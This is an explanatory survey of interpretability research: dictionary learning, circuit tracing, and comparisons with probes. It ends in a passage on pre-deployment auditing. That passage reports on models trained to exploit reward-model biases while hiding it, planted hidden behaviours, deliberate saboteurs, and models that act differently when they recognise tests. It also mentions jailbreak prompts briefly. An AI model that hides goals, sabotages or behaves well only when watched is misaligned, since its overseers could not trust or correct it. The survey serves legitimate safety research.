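The same dictionary could have reconstructed the vector perfectly with 1.3 of "San Francisco" and 1.5 of "bridges", but the penalty would have been 0.28, making the loss higher. Training therefore favours the single specialised feature, which is also easier to interpret. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. It learns directions that keep the loss low over an enormous number of activation vectors, and researchers then have to work out what those directions mean.

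### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this at Anthropic on a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 features, about 4 per cent of which never fired. Individual features responded to, for example, DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. To measure how much the dictionary missed, the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The model kept about 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer normally provides.

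It was a better result than labelling neurons had produced, but the model was tiny and had no practical use. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues wrote that the major concern had been that the method might not scale to the best models. They applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model Anthropic was then selling. Their paper is dated 21 May 2024, 11 weeks after Sonnet's release on 4 March. By contrast, GPT-2 XL had been out for more than three years before GPT-4 labelled its neurons.

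The researchers studied only the running list of numbers that passes between Sonnet's layers, and only at the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. This list is also smaller than an MLP layer, so it takes less computation to work with. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which for the largest dictionary is less than one in 100,000. All three reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

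Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features, roughly 12 million against 1 million. Some of the dead features may just have been very rare, since a feature that fires once in 100 million tokens would usually not appear in a sample of 10 million.

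One of the working features fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Others fired on both code with security flaws and general discussion of such flaws. The researchers could change what the model wrote by turning features up or down, and Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up. These experiments went further than Huang and colleagues' tests on labelled neurons, because changing a feature produced behaviour that fitted its label.

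The researchers also found features for deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since even a model that never lies needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a novel.

In June 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. Only 7 per cent of the features were dead. When they replaced GPT-4's own activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute, a difference that takes a great deal of money and engineering to make up. This is probably the most informative published figure on the understanding gap, because it expresses what the dictionary missed in terms of capability. The lost part does not necessarily contain exactly the abilities that the weaker model would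 lack, but nobody could assume that the dictionary had captured those abilities.

### Why it looked like a problem that money could solve

Templeton and colleagues found that their dictionaries followed a scaling law, a regular relation between training resources and loss that was already familiar to developers of language models. With the best dictionary size and training time for each compute budget, the loss fell approximately as a power of the compute used, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by about the same fraction. A laboratory could therefore forecast roughly what a larger dictionary would achieve before training it, which had never been possible with hand analysis of circuits.

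Researchers could also automate the labelling. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system that uses language models to write descriptions of dictionary features and check them, with five new scoring methods. Dictionaries had made labelling harder because they can contain millions of features, too many for any team to read one at a time. In July 2024, Olah wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important open problem, but that "very significant progress" since then had allowed him to turn to the hurdles beyond it.

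The weak point of the argument was that the scaling law predicted the loss, which measures only reconstruction and sparsity. A laboratory that spends more gets a lower loss. Templeton and colleagues found that low loss tended to go with readable features and called it a useful proxy, but they were not very confident that it was the best thing to minimise, and they conceded that they had no gold standard for judging a dictionary. The loss could therefore fall steadily while the features misrepresented what the model does.

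### What a feature's name leaves out

Templeton and colleagues named features largely by looking at the text that activated them most strongly. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match) how well text at different activation levels matched a feature's description. They did this in detail for four features, which they chose for their straightforward meanings and said were not representative.

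*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique published online, objects that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. According to the critique, most of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations are weak and occur on text unrelated to the bridge. This may not be a serious problem, because a strong activation may affect the model much more than a weak one. But anyone who used the feature as an alarm would have to choose an activation threshold, and the feature's name doesn't indicate where to set it.

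A feature can also fail to activate when its concept is present. This is harder to check because someone has to find the concept in a large amount of text without using the feature. Nicholas Turner and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search for the same four concepts, with 160,000 snippets of text for each. The bridge turned up too rarely to test. The features for the other three concepts, which included brain science and transport infrastructure, missed some relevant snippets. The researchers found that the loose descriptions did not fit the features perfectly and that several features seemed to cover a broad topic together, but they were unsure whether this fully explained the misses. Anthropic asked readers to treat such notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, so they are weak evidence. The problem is still serious for safety, because a developer who watches one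 feature named "deception" would miss any deception that the model represents through related features.

A good average score may be weak evidence of what a model has learned. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish these dictionaries from those of trained models. Some features of trained models clearly do reflect learned computation, but we can't tell how many from the averages.

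### Faults in the dictionaries

Barez and colleagues list several ways sparse autoencoders fail, including dead features, duplicates, splitting, absorption and instability between training runs. Later designs have dealt with some of these problems much better than others.

Dead features were mostly an engineering problem. Ordinary training doesn't correct a feature that never fires, so it stays dead. Gao and colleagues initialized each feature's encoder weights to align with its decoder direction, and added a second training objective that made dead features reconstruct what the live ones missed. These changes kept the dead share at 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million features. This avoids a lot of wasted computation, though a feature that fires is not necessarily meaningful.

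The sparsity penalty also shrinks the value of every active feature below its best fit. In the example above, the best fit along the bridge direction would be 1.98, but the loss is lowest at 1.93 because the smaller value reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Gao and colleagues avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the most active features on each token. Researchers at Google DeepMind kept a penalty but based it on the number of active features, each of which had to pass a learned threshold. Both designs reconstruct activations more accurately at the same level of sparsity. Researchers still have to choose that level, and different choices give different features.

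Splitting occurs when researchers enlarge a dictionary and one feature becomes several. Bricken and colleagues had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it became three, one of which mostly responded to digits. Splitting can add real detail, but the method has no criterion for when to stop enlarging the dictionary, so researchers can't use it to determine how many features a model has independently of the dictionary's size.

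Some concepts may not be single directions. Olah gives the example of the days of the week, which a model might arrange in a continuous shape, with midnight on Tuesday lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. A dictionary can cover such a shape only with a set of separate directions, and a larger dictionary can always divide it more finely. Olah argues that most of the field's methods would still work, as long as features still add together and grow stronger by scaling. But a list of millions of features may partly consist of slices of a smaller number of concepts.

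Absorption is a more troubling fault because it results from the loss itself. In the worked example, the text was about a bridge in San Francisco, but the "San Francisco" and "bridges" features were both zero because the specialised feature already represented both concepts. David Chanin and colleagues documented the effect in 2024 with features for the first letters of words. A feature that seemed to detect every word beginning with a certain letter did not fire on some of those words, because features for those specific words had absorbed the information. A researcher who inspected only the text on which the general feature fired would not see these failures. They are also hard to predict, because they depend on which specialised features happened to form.

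In 2025 Bart Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption with Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls. The first few thousand features must reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. This keeps the early features general, because they have to work without the specialised ones that come later. The whole dictionary reconstructs activations somewhat less accurately as a result, so it does worse on the scaling curve even though it has less absorption. This is one more reason to be careful about treating the loss as a measure of understanding.

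Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and changed only the random starting values. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, but only 30 per cent appeared in both. If the features were the model's natural parts, a second run should have found most of them again. A milder reading is that the model has far more features than either dictionary could hold, and each run found a different selection. Both readings undermine any claim that one dictionary is the definitive list of a model's concepts. Thomas Fel and colleagues made dictionaries for image models more consistent by building every direction from actual activation vectors, but consistency alone does not show that the model uses those directions.

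### Features too rare to find

Olah argued that Anthropic's dictionary was missing most of Claude's features, which seems to be the problem that extra spending is least able to solve. By his count, the dictionary contained about 13 million features, and he thought these were "only scratching the surface". It had features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks. By this reasoning, the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, and probably more. Olah compared the missing features to dark matter, which people cannot see but can detect through its effects.

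His estimate is rough. He assumes that a model needs a separate feature for each coffee shop, when it might combine more general features for the street, the trade and the name. If he is right, though, a full dictionary would need about 1.3 billion features, a hundred times 13 million. Templeton and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a dictionary is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and that for the best results both should grow with the available compute, the features somewhat faster. A hundredfold increase in features would then multiply the compute needed by much more than a hundred, and by 10,000 if the steps grew in proportion. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or even trillions of features.

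Olah noted that rare features matter less to a model's ordinary behaviour, though that doesn't much help anyone looking for rare and dangerous behaviour. He left open whether someone could invent a form of dictionary learning that was orders of magnitude more efficient. He thought that without one, features below a certain frequency might be effectively impossible to resolve.

Even a complete dictionary would have covered only one point in the middle of Sonnet. It would have shown which features the model represented there, but not how earlier layers produced them or how later layers used them. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to tell whether their features faithfully captured the model's computations.

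## 2025: computations traced in a deployed model, and feature dictionaries tested against simpler tools

In March 2025 Anthropic published a way to trace some of the steps between a prompt and an answer, which feature dictionaries leave out. It applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released five months earlier. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the findings in Haiku. Around the same time, other researchers tested whether feature dictionaries did practical jobs better than simpler tools, and mostly found that they didn't.

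### A stand-in for the model

Much of a transformer's computation happens in its MLP layers, where the neurons are hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for them, called a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activations it reads, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. It does so with a large list of features, few of which are active at once. In the version used for Haiku, a feature reads at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The predicted output of the third MLP is then:

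ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here *a₁* lists the activations of the features in layer 1, and *D₁₃* holds the directions in which those features write to layer 3. Training is similar to that of a sparse autoencoder, with the error summed across all layers.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On a prompt to name Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, transcoders limited to one layer each produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. But the shorter graph no longer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, as the single-layer graph had. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter graph omits part of the mechanism.

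The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues got a lower error, 11.5 per cent, on an 18-layer research model. When they replaced all of that model's MLPs with the transcoder, the modified model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on half of a test set that left out easy tokens. Training also takes a lot of computing time. They estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

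A substitute that agrees with the original half the time is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They measure the difference between each real MLP output and the predicted one, and add it back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns (how much each head reads from each position) and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the researchers added the errors back themselves.

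### Calculating and pruning the graph

Once attention is fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error nodes. The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The source's activation is *a(s)*. The weight *w(s→t)* is the sum of all direct routes from the source's output directions to the target's input weights, including routes through attention heads.

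Suppose a "Texas" feature has three inputs. A "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.0, a "state" feature contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and an error node contributes −0.4. The total is 2.2, which becomes the Texas feature's activation if it exceeds the feature's threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs and turn each feature's inputs into shares (0.67, 0.20 and 0.13 in the example). They then multiply the shares along each path to the output and add the results. If Texas has a total share of 0.5 in the output, Dallas gets 0.67 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33 through Texas, plus its shares through any other paths.

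The researchers then keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and the connections that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the standard setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70, where 1 would mean that no important input came from an error node or a deleted one. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87. Because a person has to read the result, the researchers group similar features by hand and name each group.

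### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the two cities or worked out the state first, and it appears to have used both routes at the same time. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that favour "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

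The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and noted which California features were active. When they switched on those features in the original Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain.

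Some of these confirmations are weaker than they look. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C favouring a word. With attention fixed, suppressing A weakens B almost by definition, because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph. Changes in C and the word are better evidence, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's answers. The researchers often had to push features well below zero, or far above their usual level, to change an answer, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

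Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader check on 20 prompts, switching off every feature in each graph in turn. The influence the graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In a separate test, they made the same change to the substitute model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models still pointed in much the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers, so a short chain of steps in a graph is more trustworthy than a long one.

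The method showed that Haiku sometimes planned a rhyme before writing the line that ended in it. The researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). When they asked Haiku to continue a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the line ended in "habit" instead. They found planned words in about half of the poems they studied. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder lacked the features.

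One graph also led to a correct prediction. A user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have got 4. The graph indicated that Haiku divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. If so, a different hint should change the cosine Haiku reported, and it did. On an easier problem, where the graph showed a real calculation, Haiku reached the right answer whatever the hint. The researchers chose both prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have.

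The same caution applies to their most safety-relevant case, a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward model (the auxiliary model that scores answers during training) and to conceal that it was doing so. One feature for these biases was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format, but on only one when the format was removed. One supposed bias favoured poems followed by a verse about the poem. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. This is good evidence that the hidden goal affected the model's behaviour, but the team already knew what the goal was.

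### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are all successes, and even in those the graphs explain only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic says it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for one prompt, even one of only tens of words. Each graph explains the choice of a single token. At three hours per token, a 1,000-token answer would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work, though neighbouring tokens would share some of the analysis. By then Anthropic was also selling Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write thousands of words of reasoning before it answered.

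Fixing the attention patterns makes the calculation possible, but it leaves out how the model computes those patterns. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph showed that Haiku chose B because a feature for the correct option was active there, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. In another prompt, "Aunt Sally" appeared early on and the text later broke off after "Aunt". The graph showed only that "Sally" came from its earlier appearance. Older work had already explained this behaviour by showing that attention heads find the word that followed "Aunt" last time. The new method's inventors acknowledge that it explains less than the older work on this kind of task.

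The method also fails on unusual text. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. People who try to get around a model's safety training often use text like this, so the method may fail in the cases where developers most need it.

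The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default unless a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing his name with an invented one, Michael Batkin. This method works only when someone already has a suitable comparison in mind.

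Even the visible features may have misleading labels. The researchers ran all 10,000 two-digit additions to see exactly when each feature was active, and found that they had mislabelled some features when they relied on samples of text. For example, they had labelled a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be much less reliable for subtler matters, such as the many kinds of refusal, where nobody can list every possible input.

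In May 2025 Anthropic released software for drawing these graphs on open models. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations then replicated and extended the work. Outsiders could now check the method, but only on other models, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

### Amodei's race and the goal for 2027

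In April 2025, a month after the circuit papers, Dario Amodei used their results to argue for urgency. *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. Amodei wants a check like an MRI scan that would very probably find a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that attackers could use. He said he would bet strongly on having this within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, which is three to nine years earlier.

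Anthropic's stated goal, for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, was more ambitious than his bet. The two-year timescale in some press reports about the essay matches this goal, not his forecast. He also describes past progress generously, writing that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That is roughly the size of its largest dictionary, in which most features were dead.

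Amodei asked other AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into interpretability. As a commercial incentive, he added that Anthropic hoped interpretability would help it win customers in industries that need explanations for decisions. He also urged academics and independent researchers, particularly neuroscientists, to join the field because much of the work doesn't need huge computing resources. That is truer of the smaller experiments than of transcoders for large models.

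He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He did not want governments to require the scans themselves, since nobody could yet specify what such a law should require. He also supported controls on chip exports to China. If democracies had a lead of one or two years, he argued, they could use part of it to work on interpretability before they built the most powerful systems. That only works if companies and governments agree to slow down at that point, which export controls do not guarantee.

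The 2027 goal is hard to assess because measuring progress on "most model problems" requires knowing how many problems a model has. Developers can avoid this difficulty by planting faults and asking investigators to find them. Amodei reports that several teams found a planted fault in one such exercise, some using interpretability tools. But faults that arise by accident may be harder to find, so success on planted ones may overstate how well the tools work.

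To detect faults "reliably", a method must also raise few false alarms. Suppose a developer checks a model for 1,000 possible faults, of which 10 are real. A method that catches nine in ten real faults but wrongly flags one in 20 of the rest would give 9 correct warnings and about 50 false ones. If each warning takes hours of expert work to investigate, the developer might not check them all before release. The method would also have to work on far more than a quarter of prompts, including unusual ones.

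### Dictionaries against simpler tools

Meeting the goal with interpretability would matter little if a simpler method found the same problems. By the time Amodei's essay appeared, three groups had published comparisons of feature dictionaries with simpler methods.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of two ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The simpler tool was a linear probe, a classifier that used all the activations at one point in the model and learned from requests that people had labelled harmful or harmless. The other method applied the same kind of classifier to a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers tested both on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training) of kinds that were not in the training data. They expected the sparse autoencoder method to work better on these, because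 a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using one dictionary feature could not fit the training examples. With around 20 features it fitted them and did well on similar requests, but it was clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the dictionary on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, and this did worse than a probe on the originals, apparently because the dictionary had lost some of the information the task needed. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

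Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They noted that earlier successes, such as using features to remove a bias from a classifier, each rested on a single example, and that the comparisons varied in rigour. They collected 113 classification tasks and made them difficult in ways that should have favoured dictionaries, using few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. They compared dictionaries with logistic regression, which is a standard way to train a linear probe, and with several other common classifiers.

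Dictionary probes beat ordinary classifiers on some individual tasks, so the researchers tested whether adding the probes to a set of ordinary classifiers improved the set's overall results. They found no combination that consistently beat the ordinary classifiers alone. Dictionaries had also looked useful for finding misleading patterns and bad labels in the datasets, but simpler methods did about as well once the researchers tried them.

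*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the final results "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier version of the work. Dictionary probes had seemed to have an advantage when they combined information from many tokens, but most of it vanished when the researchers gave an ordinary probe a better way to combine tokens. The paper also questions whether reconstruction error is a good guide to usefulness, since newer autoencoders had lower error without a matching gain on probing tasks. This directly supports the doubt about scaling laws for dictionaries.

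*AxBench*, published by Wu, Arora and colleagues in January 2025, tested steering as well as detection. Steering means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept, as Anthropic had done with the Golden Gate Bridge. The study used two of Google's Gemma 2 models and hundreds of concepts taken from the labels of existing dictionary features. Another language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated zero on any of them scored zero overall.

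Asking the model to include the concept scored about 0.89 on average, the best form of extra training about 0.74, and dictionary features about 0.17. A very simple method also scored higher than dictionary features, at 0.24. It takes the average activations on text with the concept, subtracts the average on text without it, and adds the difference to the model's activations.

For detection, the same simple difference scored 0.94 and the dictionary features 0.70, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The dictionary's score rose to about 0.92 when the researchers chose a feature for each concept using labelled examples rather than the features' existing labels, so much of the failure at detection came from bad labels. But features chosen this way steered no better, so better labels would not have fixed the failure at steering.

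### Known and unknown concepts

These tests all used concepts that people had already chosen and, in most cases, labelled, whereas a dictionary learns its features without labels. In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, one reader argued that this made the test unfair. A model may represent harmfulness slightly differently from how the benchmark defines it, so a feature could capture the model's version accurately and still do worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. By this argument, a more informative test would be whether features predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses.

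Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, made the related objection that even a perfect dictionary might not have beaten the linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he had never thought the case for that was strong. He thinks a fairer test would let people read the features and exclude those that seemed irrelevant.

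A member of the DeepMind team replied that the probing result was only one reason for their change of view. Other attempts to use dictionaries had also failed, and the successes seemed narrow or contrived. If dictionaries were as good as people had hoped, uses for them should be easier to find. The team member added that a dictionary nearly as good as the probe would have been acceptable, but such a clear loss suggested that it had missed the right concept. This seems the better argument if dictionaries are meant to list all of a model's concepts, because harmful intent ought to be on the list. It is weaker against the more modest claim that dictionaries suggest things worth investigating, which people on both sides accepted.

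Marks also suggested using features to correct a model when the examples needed to retrain it are unavailable. Suppose a classifier learns to predict people's professions from short biographies and relies on their gender. With examples that separate gender from profession, a developer could retrain it. Without them, a person can still look through the features it uses and delete the ones about gender. Marks and colleagues had shown in 2024 that this worked. He thinks the same approach might separate a model's own estimate of the right answer from its prediction of what a person believes, where suitable examples could be hard to collect. Another participant doubted that developers would often be unable to produce the examples if they put in as much effort as interpretability takes. Later work also showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies did well on the original task. Marks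 accepts that this makes the demonstration less impressive, but he thinks the general argument still holds.

Looking inside models can still be useful even though dictionaries lost to linear probes. A probe also reads activations, so its success shows that they contain valuable information. But someone has to choose the concept and label examples before training a probe, and Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier. Prompting, which won in *AxBench*, doesn't look inside the model. It is an excellent way to control a cooperative model, but offers little protection against one that ignores instructions.

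Later studies strengthened the case for dictionaries in some respects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that a feature that responds to a concept often isn't the right one for making a model write about it. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, close to methods trained on labelled examples. But even three times the dictionaries' average score in *AxBench* would be only about 0.5, well below the score for prompting.

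Newer designs also helped unevenly. In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders of eight designs and found that gains on the usual measures did not reliably carry over to practical tasks. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed the model's activations slightly less accurately than the others but were much better at keeping concepts separate, and this advantage was greater in larger autoencoders.

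The best evidence that feature dictionaries help with discovery comes from research on text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used dictionary features to suggest what distinguishes one set of documents from another, such as popular headlines from unpopular ones. On real datasets, this produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as recent methods that ask a language model for ideas, and used a small fraction of the computation. But these findings were about documents, and finding an unknown fault in a model is a different task. When Anthropic's teams searched for a planted fault, according to Marks, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using the dictionary. That method requires access to the training data, which outside auditors seldom have.

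## 2025–2026: interpretability in the safety checks of new models

AI companies usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and what they found. Anthropic's cards now include evidence from inside the model as well as records of its behaviour. Readers can't easily tell from the cards alone how much this evidence helps, and exercises with planted faults give a clearer test.

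### Searching for planted faults

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a contest using the model they had trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward model. Four teams tried to find this hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found it, using feature dictionaries, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed.

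The result is good evidence that more access helps an auditor, but weaker evidence that interpretability does, because every team that could look inside the model could also search its training data. Only one team had restricted access, so its failure might partly be bad luck.

Anthropic later gave AI agents the same challenge. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that uncovered the hidden goal by chatting with the model, analysing data and using interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that agents with a tool for describing activations in plain language can find a planted fault without the training data. This is better evidence for interpretability, because access to the training data was the main alternative explanation for the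 human teams' success.

Interpretability played a more modest role in a larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or arguing against AI regulation. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it, from example conversations or from synthetic documents, with two methods of training the model not to confess. Models taught from documents admitted the behaviour on about 51 per cent of prompts before the training against confession, and on about 2 per cent after the more effective method.

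An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. When it could only hold conversations, it found the hidden behaviour about 37 per cent of the time. The best tools raised this to just over 50 per cent. They used a second language model to write varied prompts, which brought out behaviours that the agent's own questions missed, and did not look inside the model. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the models that were easier to audit.

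Internal tools made a large difference on some models. One group of models argued against AI regulation, and an agent that could only talk to them never found this behaviour. The agent found it 88 per cent of the time when it could use an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A sparse autoencoder also gave useful hints, because features labelled "AI governance and oversight" were among the most active on ordinary prompts. But agents often dropped a good tool after a few tries or followed a false lead. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that reliably produced the right evidence when tested alone often failed to improve the agent's results.

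The scoring was also generous, because the agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. A developer given ten guesses about a new model would still have to work out which one to believe.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents were much easier to audit than those that learned it from conversations. This is the main difficulty in applying these results to natural faults, which arise unplanned from ordinary training. Tests on planted faults can show that a tool can find faults of that kind, but not how often it would find faults of unknown kinds. The auditor of a real model also doesn't know whether there is any fault to find.

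*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) resembled a real release decision more closely because it included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and wrongly accused neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the result supports only the claim that Anthropic would notice a model that sabotaged it openly. Two harmless models are also far too few to estimate how often the audit raises a false alarm.

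### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld some test results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, for this reason. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison, Haiku often wrote that it was in a test when placed in extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and false accusations of financial crime. Anthropic suspected that Haiku was also aware of being tested when it did not mention it, and did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

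To look for awareness that a model doesn't put into words, researchers can use the simple difference of activations that did well in *AxBench*. Here they compare two prompts that are alike except that one describes a test:

v = h(test) − h(no test)

If they scale *v* to a length of 1, the product h·v measures how strongly any later activation *h* points in the test direction. They can also suppress the representation by subtracting some of it:

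h′ = h − αv

If *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (2, 1), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 1.5 times *v* changes the activation to (1.1, −0.2) and lowers the score to 0.5. Anything the model represents at right angles to *v* stays the same. In a real model, the direction may also carry other information, so suppressing it can change more than the researchers intended.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the most detailed of these experiments. The researchers used four directions derived from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They also used ten features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these features had become more active on tests of misbehaviour during Sonnet's training. The researchers suppressed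 one direction at a time, at every token, and chose the strength by trial and error, since too little had no visible effect and too much made the model incoherent.

The main test consisted of honeypots, invented situations that give a model a chance to do something wrong. The researchers also tried scenarios about research sabotage and financial crime.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was in a test | Misbehaviour, normal | Misbehaviour, awareness suppressed | Misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 |
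|---|---|---|---|---|
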